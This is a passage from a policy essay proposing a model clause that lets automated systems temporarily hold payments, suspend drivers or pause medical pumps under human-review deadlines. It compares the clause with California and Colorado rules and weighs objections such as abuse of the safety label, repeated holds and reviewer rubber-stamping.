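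Compensation is also difficult when nobody can establish what happened in the car. Under paragraph 6, the driver gets nothing unless the accusation "proves unfounded". A fairer version might pay him his usual earnings for the automatic part of the suspension unless the platform upholds the accusation. If he usually earns €20 an hour, six hours would cost the platform €120.

EU countries couldn't adopt the clause for platform workers unless EU legislators first amended the Platform Work Directive.

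### A hospital alarm

An alarm that only calls a nurse doesn't need the clause, because the nurse decides what to do. Suppose instead that a pump is giving a patient an opioid after surgery. A sensor detects that his breathing is dangerously slow, and the software pauses the pump.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 plainly allow this, because the patient could suffer brain damage within minutes and a nurse can restart the pump with one button. But a 24-hour deadline would be far too long, since a false alarm would leave the patient in severe pain all day. The hospital would need a deadline of a few minutes.

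Paragraph 4 would then be dangerous. If every nurse on the ward is busy with another emergency and the deadline passes, the hold ends and the pump starts giving more opioid to a patient who can hardly breathe. The clause needs another sentence for cases like this:

> *If ending a hold on medical or industrial equipment would endanger life, the hold continues and the organisation must immediately call a second qualified person.*

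The sentence applies only to equipment because a platform might otherwise claim that every driver it suspends would endanger life. It also doesn't cover stopping a ventilator, because that fails the reversibility condition.

The next table compares the clause with the two US state laws. Its answers are inferred from the legal texts and summaries of them.

| Automatic hold | California from 2027 | Colorado from 2027 | Model clause |
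|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious payment | Allowed; the rules may not apply, because federal law governs much of banks' customer data | Allowed; the fraud exclusion probably removes the right to human review | Allowed, with human review by the deadline |
| Driver accused of assault | Allowed if the driver can appeal to a person | Allowed; the Act covers employment only where there is or may be an employer and an employee, so most drivers are probably outside it | Allowed if no person can act in time, with a short deadline |
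| Opioid pump | Probably outside the rules, because other law governs most patient data | Allowed; the patient may be able to request review later | Allowed, but only safe with the added sentence |

California's rules apply to the driver because they count suspension and termination as significant decisions, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips explains. The rules cover independent contractors as well as employees.

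### Would every company call its decisions safety measures?

Companies would certainly try to label ordinary decisions as safety measures, because the label would let them act before a person decides. The clause makes this harder by requiring evidence of a specific hazard and a serious harm that delay would probably cause. A driver's low customer rating, for instance, wouldn't normally qualify. Legislators could add California's "solely" condition, so that a company loses the permission if it also uses the hold to cut costs or punish complaints.

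If a bank must compensate innocent customers for holding their payments, it has less reason to overuse its permission to do so. Suppose a two-hour hold on a €4,800 payment costs an innocent customer €20 and the bank €1, and the bank must refund any fraud it lets through. Without compensation, the bank saves money by holding every payment with more than about a 0.02 percent chance of being fraudulent. If it must also cover the customer's €20, that threshold rises to about 0.4 percent, close to the level that is best for everyone combined.

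Requiring a company to compensate people it suspends works less well when the company doesn't have to pay for the harm it fails to prevent. A platform that must compensate suspended drivers, but pays little when a driver assaults a passenger, would have a reason to suspend too few drivers. Legislators would then also need to make the platform liable for ignoring credible reports.

Published error rates would help, though a high rate of false alarms doesn't prove abuse if the holds are very short. The company's own reviewers also produce these figures, and they can make the detector look accurate by confirming whatever it did. A regulator should therefore re-examine a random sample of holds itself.

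### Would repeated holds become permanent exclusion?

A company could place one hold after another on the same customer, since software that flags a customer as suspicious on Monday will probably still do so on Tuesday. A limit on each hold does little if the company can start another a minute later. Paragraph 4 therefore treats holds based on the same facts as one hold and limits their total length to seven days. To exclude the customer for longer, the company must make an ordinary decision, with whatever human involvement and right of appeal the law normally requires.

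A company might still claim that each hold rests on new facts, because every payment is a new event. Legislators could add a second limit that doesn't depend on the facts, such as no more than 72 hours of automatic holds on one person in any 30 days. Once the limit is reached, a human would have to approve each new hold before it took effect.

A second limit would create its own safety risk. A customer whom criminals target repeatedly could use up the 72 hours within a week, and the next theft might succeed while the bank's software waited for an employee. Banks could reduce that risk by letting customers ask for continued automatic protection. The same option wouldn't suit a suspended driver, who might feel forced to agree to it.

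### Would human review become a formality?

The evidence on approval fatigue makes this the most serious of the three objections. When a law requires prior approval, a tired reviewer clicks "approve" and the machine's decision takes effect. Under the model clause, the hold ends if the reviewer does nothing, so neglect releases whoever the machine blocked, even if that person is a thief.

The clause would still fail if reviewers clicked "extend" without thinking. Requiring written reasons would slow careless extensions, but software can write plausible ones. Colorado's definition offers a better test, because an inspector can check whether the reviewer looked at primary evidence such as the payment history or the passenger's report. The inspector could also test reviewers with planted cases that include both real and false alarms.

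Reviewers also need a manageable number of cases to review each one carefully. The regulator could require a company to show that it has enough reviewers before it starts using automatic holds. A company with too few would have to hire more, improve its detector or limit the holds to its most serious alarms.
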